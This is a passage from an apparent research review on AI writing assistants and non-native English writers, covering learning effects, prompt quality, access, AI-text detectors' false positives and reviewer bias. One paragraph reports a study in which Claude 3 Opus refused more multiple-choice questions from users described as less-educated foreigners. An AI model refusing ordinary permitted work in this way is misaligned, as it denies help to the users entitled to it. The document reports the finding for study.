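| Surface features, such as spelling and grammar | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Deeper features, such as structure and content | 0.31 | 0.54 |

The grammar gains disappeared while the gains in structure and content lasted, which is a little surprising because the older tools were best at correcting grammar. Students may accept a corrected verb without thinking about it, whereas a comment that a paragraph doesn't follow from the last one forces them to work out why. The later figures are less reliable than the immediate ones because there are probably fewer delayed tests to pool. Feng, Li and Zhang (2025), in *What does AI bring to second language writing?*, found that researchers in this field favour short experiments.

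Second-language learners seemed to benefit most, with an effect of 0.77 on surface features, which was borderline significant, and 0.46 on deeper ones. The −0.02 in the table covers all learners, so second-language learners may keep more of their grammar gains than it suggests. Feedback from Grammarly and Pigai, another automated tool, significantly improved writing, while the effect of ChatGPT's feedback was not significant. The differences between tools were not significant either, so these results are not evidence that ChatGPT is worse. The meta-analysis also found that little of the improvement carried over to new writing tasks, which matters for students who will write their next essay without help.

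Explaining corrections may help, but the evidence is thin. In *Explanations from ChatGPT*, Mousazadeh (2026) randomly divided 50 intermediate learners of English in Iran, aged 15 to 20, into two groups. Both groups wrote two argumentative essays and revised them using feedback from ChatGPT 3.5, but only one group's feedback explained the rule behind each correction. Both groups started out correctly fixing about 68% of their errors. By the end, the group that got explanations fixed 78.6% and the other group 71.2%, though students had the feedback in front of them when they made these fixes. The groups' final scores for overall writing differed by 0.08 points on a four-point scale (95% interval −0.32 to 0.48), but a trial this small could easily miss a useful effect. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the feedback itself taught the students anything.

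*When Scaffolding Breaks* (2025), a study in Korean schools, came closer to separating what pupils can write with help from what they can write without it. During 2024, pupils learning English used a chatbot called WriteAid in class, which mostly gave hints and explanations instead of finished answers. Even among the weakest pupils, 86.2% of the sentences they built with it were grammatical. Two to three weeks later, the pupils wrote about the same topic without the chatbot or the teacher's help. The strongest correctly reused 65.8% of the sentences they had built with WriteAid, the middle group 37.8% and the weakest 14.0%.

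The study's design produces part of that gradient, because the researchers sorted pupils into strong, middle and weak by their marks on the same unaided essay. A pupil who remembered more good sentences was therefore more likely to count as strong. Remembering a sentence is also different from being able to write a new one like it. Still, 14% is very low, which suggests that weak pupils, who most need to learn, retain little from a correct sentence on the day.

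The pupils' questions may explain why. The strongest pupils asked more often than the others for the English for a particular word (25% of their questions) or for confirmation that something was right (16%). The weakest asked for a whole sentence or a missing part of one in 23% of their questions. The middle and weakest groups also expressed confusion or annoyance about three times as often as the strongest. One pupil, tired of hints, typed "Give me the right answer!!" A tool that withholds answers may teach more, but pupils at home can switch to one that provides them.

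Research outside language teaching shows the same difference between performance and learning more clearly. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 people did a programming task with an assistant and 26 did it without. The assisted group scored 0.89 out of 1 on the task, against 0.69 for the others, but only 0.41 against 0.53 on a quiz about the material straight afterwards. The gap in quiz scores was about the same two days later, so the assisted group had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. By then, 41% of them couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, against 4% of the others. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in maths homework, where students finished faster once chatbots were available but retained less in supervised tests. Writing in a second language may differ, because a finished English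 paragraph also gives the writer something to read and imitate, but there is no obvious reason it would avoid the problem entirely.

Teachers can use AI to help them give feedback while leaving the revising to students, whereas a chatbot that rewrites a draft does that work for them. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), researchers randomly assigned eleven teaching assistants in a large undergraduate course to use software that suggested comments on student drafts or the same software without suggestions, then swapped the groups for the next assignment. Students revised their drafts better when their teaching assistant had the suggestions.

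How much the lost practice matters depends on what the course is for. A chemistry student who lets an assistant correct her use of "a" and "the" loses practice in English but not in chemistry, and may have more time for chemistry. In an English course, she would lose practice in what she came to learn. Many non-native students need English as well as their subject, such as a chemist who will later work in Manchester.

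### Do weaker prompts get weaker answers?

A chatbot can only help all writers equally if it answers requests in imperfect English as well as those in fluent English. Researchers have tested this in four different ways.

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native English speakers across ten kinds of task. On questions with one right answer, GPT-4o was correct for 94% of native speakers' prompts and 93% of non-native speakers'. The gap was significant for three of the five models and never much more than one percentage point. The models did better for non-native speakers when judging how positive a food review was (84% against 77% for GPT-4o). Most participants described their English as advanced, so these results are weak evidence about beginners.

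When the researchers told Claude 3 Sonnet that a prompt's author was a non-native speaker, its accuracy fell from 87% to 63%, partly because it began answering in Spanish, French or Indonesian. Accuracy also fell to 63% when they falsely described native speakers as non-native, so the label mattered more than the writer's English.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) reports an experiment in which the questions were in standard English and only the supposed user varied. The researchers put a short biography before each multiple-choice question, such as that of Alexei, a villager from Russia with little schooling and shaky English. Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.8% from highly educated foreign users and 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 almost never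 refused anyone. The researchers acknowledge that the biographies are caricatures, and most of the harm came from the combination of little schooling and foreign origin. The result matters most for chatbots that remember personal details between conversations. The 2026 conference version has nearly the same abstract, so its date isn't evidence that current models behave this way.

The most worrying results come from *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models on six standard test sets that a language model had rewritten in the English of beginner and intermediate learners from ten language backgrounds. Scores fell by an average of 10.9% on tests of knowledge and 22.6% on tests of reasoning. The table shows two of the reasoning tests, school maths problems and WinoGrande, which asks which of two things a sentence refers to. The beginner columns are averages over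 the ten backgrounds.

| Model | Maths, standard English | Maths, beginner English | WinoGrande, standard English | WinoGrande, beginner English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94.9 | 75.6 | 83.7 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 91.1 | 75.5 | 86.4 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 76.7 | 82.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 76.7 | 91.1 | 44.6 |
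| GPT-4o mini | 93.0 | 71.9 | 70.5 | 38.5 |
| o4-mini | 96.4 | 76.5 | 85.6 | 43.6 |

These falls probably reflect the rewriting more than the models' abilities. Guessing on WinoGrande should give about 50%, and every model scored below that, which suggests that many rewritten questions no longer had their original answer. On the maths problems, models of quite different strength scored within five points of each other, as they would if about a fifth of the problems had become impossible to solve. In one of the researchers' examples, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" becomes "Joe has twice many car Robert", and a later clause loses the words that show which things to compare. The researchers used a second model to reject rewrites that changed the meaning, but human checkers found that about one in six of those it accepted still did. Real learners leave out words too, but they usually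 know what they are asking and can add a detail if the answer is wrong.

The newest test, from September 2026, uses requests much closer to what students type. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and another model scored the answers out of five. Fluency had five parts, each on a four-point scale: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and formatting). Each extra point on a scale kept in the analysis raised the answer's score by 0.04 to 0.14, so going from the bottom of a scale to the top could add up to 0.42. That is about twice the gain from using a model ten times as large.

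The models did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but the answers did reflect thin content, weak organisation and limited vocabulary in the requests. A nursing student who types "write email professor I sick no exam" would get correct English, but perhaps not the request for a new date that a fuller prompt would have produced. Some of this isn't about English, since a vague request gets a vaguer answer in any language. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meaning, better grammar was linked to slightly worse answers, while better content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped. The scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of 0.55), and the test covered first answers only, so it leaves out anything a student gains by asking again. It also included no proprietary models such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, so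 it retests the problem but not the chatbots that many students use.

Errors in a prompt matter less for some tasks. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports that they made six models worse at following instructions but did not worsen their translations. A student with weak English could also write the request in her own language. That worked imperfectly in the Korean classrooms, where pupils wrote over half of their questions wholly or partly in Korean. Korean often leaves out the subject of a sentence, and the chatbot sometimes guessed the wrong one.

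An imperfect prompt probably reduces the quality of help very little for students with advanced English and more for beginners. The size of the loss for beginners is uncertain because the only tests with beginner-level English used machine-generated versions of it.

### Paying for help and knowing how to use it

Price could also make the help unequal. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, ChatGPT users had to pay $20 a month for it, as The Conversation pointed out at the time. Yu and colleagues' study covered that period, so part of the small income gap they found may reflect who could pay. The gap may have narrowed since, because free chatbots have improved a great deal. But the best available model still tends to cost money, and $20 is a much bigger share of a student's budget in Dhaka than in Boston.

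Schools often buy access for everyone, which helps only students whose schools can afford it. The educators interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) complained that companies sell many tools only to whole schools or districts. One predicted, "Well-off districts are gonna pay for this stuff and struggling districts aren't." This worry is reasonable, but it does not measure what students lost.

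Some companies also don't serve every country. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI did not offer it in Iran or mainland China, yet Mousazadeh's learners in the Iranian city of Mahabad received feedback from it. Such blocks favour students with a teacher or friend who knows a way round them.

Lack of writing skill may be a more lasting obstacle than price. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) cites an argument by education technology researcher Mark Warschauer and his colleagues that multilingual writers benefit from chatbots but must already write fairly well to use them fully. The Korean pupils fit this pattern, as do the freelancers who edited their generated letters most carefully. Warschauer told KQED that he expects the income gap to fade as poorer students get used to the tools, and the larger gains of international students to last. Yu was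 more pessimistic about his own classes, where more and more students were submitting text that "seems reasonable but doesn't make a lot of sense".

Research shows most clearly that non-native students, especially those with weaker English, can hand in more correct and fluent work while they have a writing assistant. Feedback on their drafts also seems to improve how they structure an argument, and that improvement can last after the feedback stops. There is no good evidence yet that corrections improve their grammar when they later write without the tool, or that any of this raises their course grades.

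## AI detectors and false accusations

Teachers who use AI detectors to check for writing assistants may wrongly accuse students who wrote every word themselves. The risk depends on the detector's false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts it labels as AI-generated. A small 2023 experiment found a rate of about 61% for essays by learners of English and about 5% for essays by American schoolchildren. Later tests have found anything from no gap to a large one. Much of that variation comes from what each detector measures and which texts the researchers gave it.

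### How detectors work

A plagiarism checker can show a teacher the page a student copied from, but an AI detector has only the text and returns a score that the teacher can't check against anything.

The simplest detectors use token statistics. They average the log probability that a language model assigns to each token in a text, which amounts to measuring the text's perplexity, and label the text as machine-written if it is predictable enough. Some versions average each token's rank among the model's predictions, or the model's uncertainty at each position.

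Chatbots build their text out of probable tokens, so detectors score it as predictable. A sentence like "This problem is very important and we must solve it" also scores as predictable, and it is a natural one for someone who learned English from a textbook. James Zou, who worked on the 2023 experiment, explains in Optics & Photonics News' *AI detectors show bias* that common English words lower an essay's perplexity and make detectors more likely to flag it.

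Some subjects are predictable whoever writes about them, which is a problem for a plain average. Zero-shot detectors, which need no examples of machine text to learn from, try to allow for this by comparing probabilities. Fast-DetectGPT compares the writer's words with the words the model itself would have put in the same places. If the writer's are just as probable, the text looks generated. Binoculars uses two models and calculates a ratio:

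$$B = \frac{\text{first model's average surprise at the text}}{\text{first model's average surprise at the second model's guesses}}$$

Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability. To take invented figures, a human-written methods section on a routine chemical procedure might have an average surprise of only 2.0, low enough that a detector using the average alone could mistake it for machine writing. If the second model's guesses score 1.6, the ratio is 1.25. A chatbot's version of the same section might score 1.5, which gives a ratio of 0.94 against the same 1.6. A threshold between the two ratios would separate the texts, even though both are predictable.

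Developers build trained classifiers by collecting texts that they have labelled as human or AI-generated and training a program to predict the label. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) describes two approaches. Some developers choose the features, such as perplexity or measures of style, while others let a language model find its own. The second approach tends to be slightly more accurate, but its accuracy can drop sharply on new topics, and it is hard to find out why the program labelled a text as it did.

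A classifier learns whatever separates its human and AI examples, including accidental differences. If most of the human examples come from fluent native writers, it may classify plain, careful English as AI-written. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (May 2026) argues that trained classifiers, like probability-based methods, largely pick up how typical a text is. If so, training alone will not protect people who write typical prose.

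### The 2023 experiment

In March 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven widely used detectors, including GPTZero and Originality.AI, for *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They used 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays all dated from 2020 or earlier, so no chatbot had written them. The published average false-positive rate for these essays was 61.3%, according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’*, compared with about 5% for the American essays.

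Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector, so a teacher who kept trying detectors until one flagged the essay would have accused almost every writer. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays (20%). If their mistakes had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most 3%. Instead, they tended to make mistakes on the same essays, and those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. When a second detector also flags an essay, that is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

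Liang and colleagues tested the role of vocabulary by having ChatGPT change the word choices in both sets of essays. When it made the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays more varied, the average rate at which detectors flagged them as AI-written fell from 61% to 12%. When it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. Each essay was compared with its own rewritten version, so differences in topic or age cannot explain either change. But some of the extra flags on the American essays may have been correct, because ChatGPT had rewritten them. The fall for the TOEFL essays is better evidence of vocabulary's effect, because flags became rarer even though ChatGPT had helped write the text.

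They also measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, whose submission deadline was two months before ChatGPT's release. Authors in countries where English is not the main language wrote more predictable abstracts (p = .035), and the difference remained after adjustment for reviewers' scores. But the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give p of about .07.

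The experiment's main weakness is that the two groups differ in much more than their first language. One wrote essays for a language exam and the other for an American school assessment, at a different age and on different topics. The usual objection, sample size, matters less. With 91 essays, the margin of error for one detector is about ten percentage points either way, far less than the gap of 56 points. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, makes the relevant point that if more regimented tasks produce text that looks more machine-like, part of a gap between groups may come from the conditions under which each group writes. People preparing for a language exam often learn set phrases and a set essay plan.

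Most of the seven detectors used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and their developers have had more than three years to replace them. The experiment is good evidence of the risk students faced in spring 2023, but not of the risk today.

### Later tests that found little or no gap

In 2024, Yang Jiang and three colleagues, including Hao, built their own detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test run by Jiang's employer, ETS. The detectors identified ChatGPT's essays with close to 100% accuracy. The researchers then used a large dataset to compare the results for native and non-native English speakers. Hao reports that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native speakers.

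Purpose-built detectors have an advantage here. ETS has a huge stock of real essays by people from all over the world answering the same questions, so a classifier trained on them can learn that humans write plain English. A university that buys a general detector for history essays and lab reports has no comparable set of essays. As a language-testing company, ETS also has an interest in showing that it can detect cheating fairly, which is a reason to want someone else to replicate the result.

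Even purpose-built detectors go out of date. Hao trained detectors on GRE-style essays from one GPT model at a time and tested each on essays from the others. Most detectors trained on a GPT-4-generation model worked well on essays from other models of that generation, but they generally did poorly on essays from o4-mini and GPT-5. Training on essays from all the models solved this. But retraining changes a detector, so its false-positive rates for native and non-native writers need to be tested again each time.

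Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated the 2023 comparison in Czech with detectors from 2025. They tested a simple classifier that counts words, a classifier built on a Czech language model, and Plagramme, a commercial detector whose makers gave them access. The table gives each detector's false-positive rate on essays by learners of Czech and by native-speaking school pupils.

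| Detector | Intermediate learners | Native schoolchildren | Proficient learners | Native speakers aged 16–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 8.7% | 6.2% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| Czech language model | 32.6% | 37.7% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% |

No detector consistently did worse on the learners' essays. But the proficient group contains only 29 essays, and Plagramme's two left-hand figures represent two essays and one essay out of 100. Equal error rates are also little comfort when they are as high as the Czech language model's. An earlier version of that detector looked biased, flagging 47.6% of the intermediate learners' essays and 28.4% of the schoolchildren's. Al Ali and colleagues traced the gap to non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character that appeared only in the schoolchildren's files. Once they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the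 detector did worse on the schoolchildren than on the learners.

The learners' Czech was also less predictable than the native speakers', the opposite of what Liang found in English. Limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but grammar and spelling mistakes make it less predictable, because a language model gives a misspelt ending a low probability. Czech has many more endings to get wrong than English, which Al Ali and colleagues think is why the mistakes mattered more there. Their result may therefore not hold for English.

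Plagramme flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays in Liang's English dataset (21 of 91) as AI-written and none of the American ones. That rate is much lower than the 61.3% average Liang reported for earlier detectors, but the gap between the two groups is still large for a product on sale in 2025. Low perplexity does not seem to explain the gap, since the detector's scores were almost unrelated to how predictable the essays were.

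Length may be part of the explanation. Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, objects that all of Liang's TOEFL essays were under 150 words. Its own AI detector requires at least 300. A score averaged over tokens varies less in a longer text, and doubling the length cuts the random variation by about 30%. Turnitin's minimum was originally 150 words, and Higher Ed Dive reported in 2023 that the company doubled it after finding that "real-world use is yielding different results from our lab".

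Turnitin tested its detector for bias on public collections of student writing, with up to 2,000 texts in each group. For texts above 300 words, both native and non-native writers had false-positive rates slightly over the company's 1% target, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. For texts between 150 and 300 words, the difference was larger and the rates were significantly above the target. The company concludes that its detector is not biased when a text meets the minimum length.

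That goes a little beyond the data. If the true false positive rates were 1% for native writers and 1.5% for non-native ones, non-native students would run a 50% higher risk, and a test with 2,000 texts in each group would miss the difference more often than not. Most of the non-native texts were also short persuasive or informative pieces, because Turnitin had no comparable collection of full-length university work. Turnitin bases its claim of a false positive rate below 1% on 800,000 papers written before ChatGPT, and the claim applies only when the detector marks at least 20% of a document as AI-generated. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work* gives Turnitin's own figure for single sentences as 4%.

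### The same manuscripts before and after editing

Any comparison of native and non-native writers risks picking up differences in topic or school as well. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this by comparing each text with an edited version of itself. They used 135,389 documents that non-native English writers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company, between 2018 and 2025, along with the versions edited by its native speakers. About half were academic papers and more than a third were admissions documents. The editors corrected grammar and improved wording but kept the author's meaning, and the company did not allow them to use AI for rewriting. In the typical document, the text they added and deleted came to 17.5% of the original.

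The researchers then ran both versions through 13 publicly available detectors. The figures below are for documents from 2018 to 2022, when almost no author could have used a chatbot, so nearly every flag is false.

| Detector | Type | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank, log-likelihood, entropy, GLTR | Token statistics | 99.8–100% | 99.9–100% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 25.2% | 31.6% |
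| LastDE+ | Zero-shot | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| BiScope | Zero-shot | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| DiVeye | Zero-shot | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | Zero-shot | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The extreme rates reflect the set-up more than non-native English. The detectors produce scores on different scales, so Park and colleagues converted each score to a number between 0 and 1 and flagged everything above 0.5, without adjusting the threshold for each detector. For log-rank, their formula flags any text whose typical word ranks better than about 245th among the language model's guesses. The typical word in these manuscripts ranked about fourth or fifth. The formula would flag almost any fluent text, whoever wrote it, which makes the detector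 useless but not biased against non-native writers.

The 93% rate for the RoBERTa detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, is also puzzling. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-2 detector flagged only 1.7% of about 60,000 Reddit posts. Research papers are very different from Reddit posts, but the gap is enormous, and it could also come from an error in running the program, such as reading its score for "human" as its score for "AI". The paper reporting the 93% rate does not rule this out. It also gives two sets of rates for the same years without explaining the difference, with RADAR at 88.3% in one and 75.8% in the other.

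The effect of editing is more reliable than the absolute rates because each document is compared with its own unedited version. The same edits made an author less than half as likely to be flagged by MAGE but over a third more likely to be flagged by LastDE+. Heavier editing generally produced larger shifts in scores. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 among the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 among the most heavily edited fifth. Still, the amount of editing explained no more than about 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes, and the shifts were large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13 detectors.

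The direction of these changes fits the Czech finding about mistakes. Removing errors makes a text easier for a language model to predict, so detectors based on probabilities mostly gave the edited version a slightly higher AI score. Liang's experiment changed vocabulary instead of errors and found the opposite effect. Improving the English therefore has no single effect on detector scores, and a biologist who pays for editing before she submits a paper can't know whether it will raise or lower her score on the detector a journal uses.

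After editing, MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 for documents from 2023 onwards, compared with 0.13 for earlier documents. Many authors had probably polished their drafts with a chatbot before sending them in, which would leave less for the editors to change.

Park and colleagues didn't test commercial detectors, the kind most universities buy. They also didn't include manuscripts by native English speakers, so the study can't show that non-native authors are worse off. Jeong works for Wordvice, which has an obvious interest in evidence that detectors misjudge edited text.

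### Commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

The best current commercial detectors rarely flag text written without AI. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts, a rate of 0.02% (95% interval up to 0.11%). The trade-off is that Pangram labelled many abstracts rewritten by a language model as fully human, between 26.5% and 45.2% depending on the field. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from a public collection, and neither flagged any. With only 200 texts, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, and because the collection is public, the vendors could have trained their products on it.

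Other products do much worse. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* summarises an audit by Jabarian and Imas (2025) that tested four detectors on 1,992 passages from six everyday genres. The freely available detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for machine text. When the auditors required a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%, only one commercial product could still detect AI text.

None of these figures separates native from non-native writers. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, come closest to doing so for a current tool. They ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect. They found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants,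 or people who had taken an English test, more often than others. They counted an essay only if GPTZero was highly confident that AI had written most of it, so a programme that acted on weaker signals might see more errors. GPTZero gave them free access, but the essays are real and, at 250 to 500 words, about as long as much student work.

This conflicts with another result summarised in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*. Stowe and colleagues (2026) found that sixteen detectors labelled essays by English learners as AI-generated more often than other essays. The summary gives no rates. Both findings could be true if the bias is large in weak detectors and too small to notice in strong ones. The learners may also have been less advanced in English than applicants to an American master's programme.

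Commercial detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles and found 118 disagreements. In 108 of them, Pangram flagged AI use and GPTZero did not. An accused student could therefore find another reputable detector that does not flag her work, though that would not prove her innocence.

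A non-native writer in 2026 probably faces a greater risk of false accusation when she has used an assistant in a way the rules allow. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested abstracts that a language model had lightly edited, the kind of help many guidelines permit. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Pangram flagged none of the unedited abstracts from 2013–15, so the editing triggered its flags.

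*ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) summarises an experiment on letters to a dermatology journal that shows the same pattern. Detectors classified 97% to 100% of the original letters as human. After ChatGPT had polished them, detectors flagged 75% to 85%, though only 15% to 25% with high confidence. *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) adds that the rate was similar whether the authors came from the US or from Asian countries where English is not the main language. Du and Koga point out that many researchers at American institutions grew up speaking another language, so the comparison only roughly separates native from non-native speakers.

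A detector can treat both groups equally in this sense and still flag non-native writers more often, because more of them use assistants. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that in 2025, 72% of biomedical papers from outside the main English-speaking countries showed signs of AI assistance, compared with 37% of papers from those countries. If all the assistance were light editing and a detector flagged 64% of edited papers, it would flag about 46% of the first group and 24% of the second. A journal that allows language editing but treats a flag as evidence of misconduct would punish writers for using help it permits, and it would more often punish non-native writers, who need that help most.

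### How many accusations would be false?

A low false-positive rate can still produce many false accusations if few people cheat. Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay, 100 of the essays are AI-generated, and the detector catches 90 of those. The number of innocent students it flags depends on how often it flags the 900 human-written essays.

| False-positive rate | Innocent students flagged | All students flagged | Share of flags that are false |
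|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 9% |
| 10% | 90 | 180 | 50% |
| 61.3% | 552 | 642 | 86% |

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of students who submit AI text, $t$ the share of those the detector catches and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are false is

$$\frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi)+t\,\pi}$$

The assumption that a tenth of students submit AI text is realistic. Anh Do, in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, cites a 2026 survey in which 12% of UK undergraduates said they had put AI-generated text straight into their work, up from 3% in 2024. At the 2024 share, a detector that caught 90% of cheats and had a 1% false-positive rate would have been wrong in about 26% of its flags, compared with 9% if a tenth of students cheated. The same detector's flags are more likely to be correct as cheating spreads, but an honest student's chance of being flagged stays at 1%.

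The share of flags that are false can be a misleading measure of fairness between groups. If international students use AI more, a smaller share of the flags against them will be false, which might make an examiner more willing to believe each one. But an international student who wrote her own essay still faces the same risk of being flagged, which is the false-positive rate for writers like her. The harm to non-native writers as a group depends on how far that rate exceeds the rate for native writers.

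The risk also builds up over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays and its errors are random, an honest student who submits 20 essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. The errors are probably not random, since all seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays in 2023. Students whose natural style resembles machine text will face most of the errors and may have to defend themselves several times.

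### Universities, journals and the people they accuse

Vanderbilt University did a similar calculation for the roughly 75,000 papers it had run through Turnitin in a year. A 1% error rate implied that about 750 were wrongly flagged, which is an upper estimate because it treats every paper as human-written. According to Do, Vanderbilt judged the tool too unreliable for assessment and switched it off, and several other US universities also moved away from automated detection around then. Do runs an education technology company and is not a neutral observer, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

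According to *AI for scientific integrity*, OpenAI also withdrew its own AI-text classifier in July 2023, citing low accuracy, and has not released a new version. Bloomberg reports that the company held back another detection tool partly out of concern for people who write English as a second language.

Many teachers kept using detectors anyway. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers said they used them regularly. Luckhurst's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, in Times Higher Education, reports on a test that found detection inconsistent. Turnitin replies in the article that it chooses to miss some AI text for the sake of students' experience, and that papers with more AI writing do get higher scores.

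Scientific publishing has started to use detectors for screening. In 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had Pangram check submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. With an error rate near 0.02%, Pangram would wrongly flag few authors who wrote without help. An author who had a chatbot correct her English could be at greater risk, depending on how the organisers treated partial assistance. Pangram labels AI-assisted text separately from fully generated text, so the organisers could treat the two differently.

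The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied banned generative AI and made applicants sign a statement that they had not used it, but it did not run their essays through a detector. By 2025, GPTZero labelled at least one essay as mostly AI-written for 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. If the programme had enforced its ban with the detector, it would have rejected international applicants at nearly twice the rate of domestic ones, and most of the flags would probably have been correct. The programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results.

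It is much harder to find out how many non-native writers have faced false accusations. In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said someone had wrongly accused them of using AI for an assignment, and the rate among Black teenagers was twice that among white and Latino ones. These are self-reports, so some of the teenagers may have been guilty, and the accusations may have come from teachers' own judgment rather than from software. The best-known individual cases concern other groups. Bloomberg describes a student named Olmsted, who says Turnitin's detector was used on her work, but it does not present her as a non-native writer. Chambers and Kelley describe an autistic student and an autistic professor, both of whom thought their style had made readers suspicious.

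The evidence on autistic writers points in the same direction, but the gap is far smaller. OpenAI's old detector flagged 1.9% of the Reddit posts from autism forums and 1.5% of those from general forums. When Chambers and Kelley cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The detector was more likely to flag more predictable posts and, before the posts were cut, shorter ones, as the research on non-native writing would suggest. But the posts in the autism forums were not more predictable on average, so predictability does not explain the difference between the two groups.

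Even a small difference in error rates can matter if the penalty is severe. A false flag on a draft may lead only to an awkward conversation, but a finding of misconduct can end a degree, and an international student who loses her place may also lose her visa. The same detector can therefore do more expected harm to a non-native student than to a native classmate, even when it wrongly flags both equally often.

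## When readers suspect AI

Readers can suspect AI writing without detection software. They notice supposed signs of it, such as a word chatbots favour or an oddly smooth paragraph, and then trust the text or its author less. A non-native writer who uses an assistant to avoid complaints about her grammar may instead face complaints that she sounds like a chatbot. How much this harms her depends on how often readers suspect her compared with a native writer, and on how they act on their suspicion.

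### From "poor English" to "sounds like AI"

The machine learning conference ICLR publishes its reviews, so researchers can compare those written before and after ChatGPT's release. Lepp and Smith collected 76,453 reviews of 20,827 papers from the 2018 to 2024 conferences. Referees did not see authors' names, though some could have recognised a paper from a preprint. Lepp and Smith trained language models on hand-labelled reviews, then used them to label each sentence by topic and as praise or criticism. One topic was clarity, which included complaints about a confusing order of sections as well as complaints about grammar.

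For every paper, they calculated the share of authors from countries whose applicants need a TOEFL score at Stanford, and the shares from Asia and from China, based on each author's earliest listed institution. The table shows how much a review changed, in standard deviations, when one of these shares rose by one standard deviation. (The paper does not give the unit for the shares, but the size of the standard errors implies it.) The estimates adjust for the review's length and for the referee's comments on other topics, such as accuracy and novelty. Asterisks mark estimates that are not distinguishable from zero.

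| Before → after ChatGPT | TOEFL-required countries | Asia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences criticising clarity | 0.022 → 0.011 | 0.026 → 0.005* | 0.021 → 0.007* |
| Sentences praising clarity | −0.018 → −0.008* | −0.029 → −0.018 | −0.031 → −0.027 |
| Overall rating | −0.042 → −0.026 | −0.038 → −0.015 | −0.031 → −0.003* |

All of these differences are small. Before ChatGPT, papers whose authors all came from Asian institutions got about one more critical sentence on clarity for every five reviews than papers with no authors from such institutions. The average review had two such sentences. After ChatGPT, the gap fell to one sentence for every 27 reviews, and the difference in ratings shrank from about 0.18 to 0.07 points out of ten.

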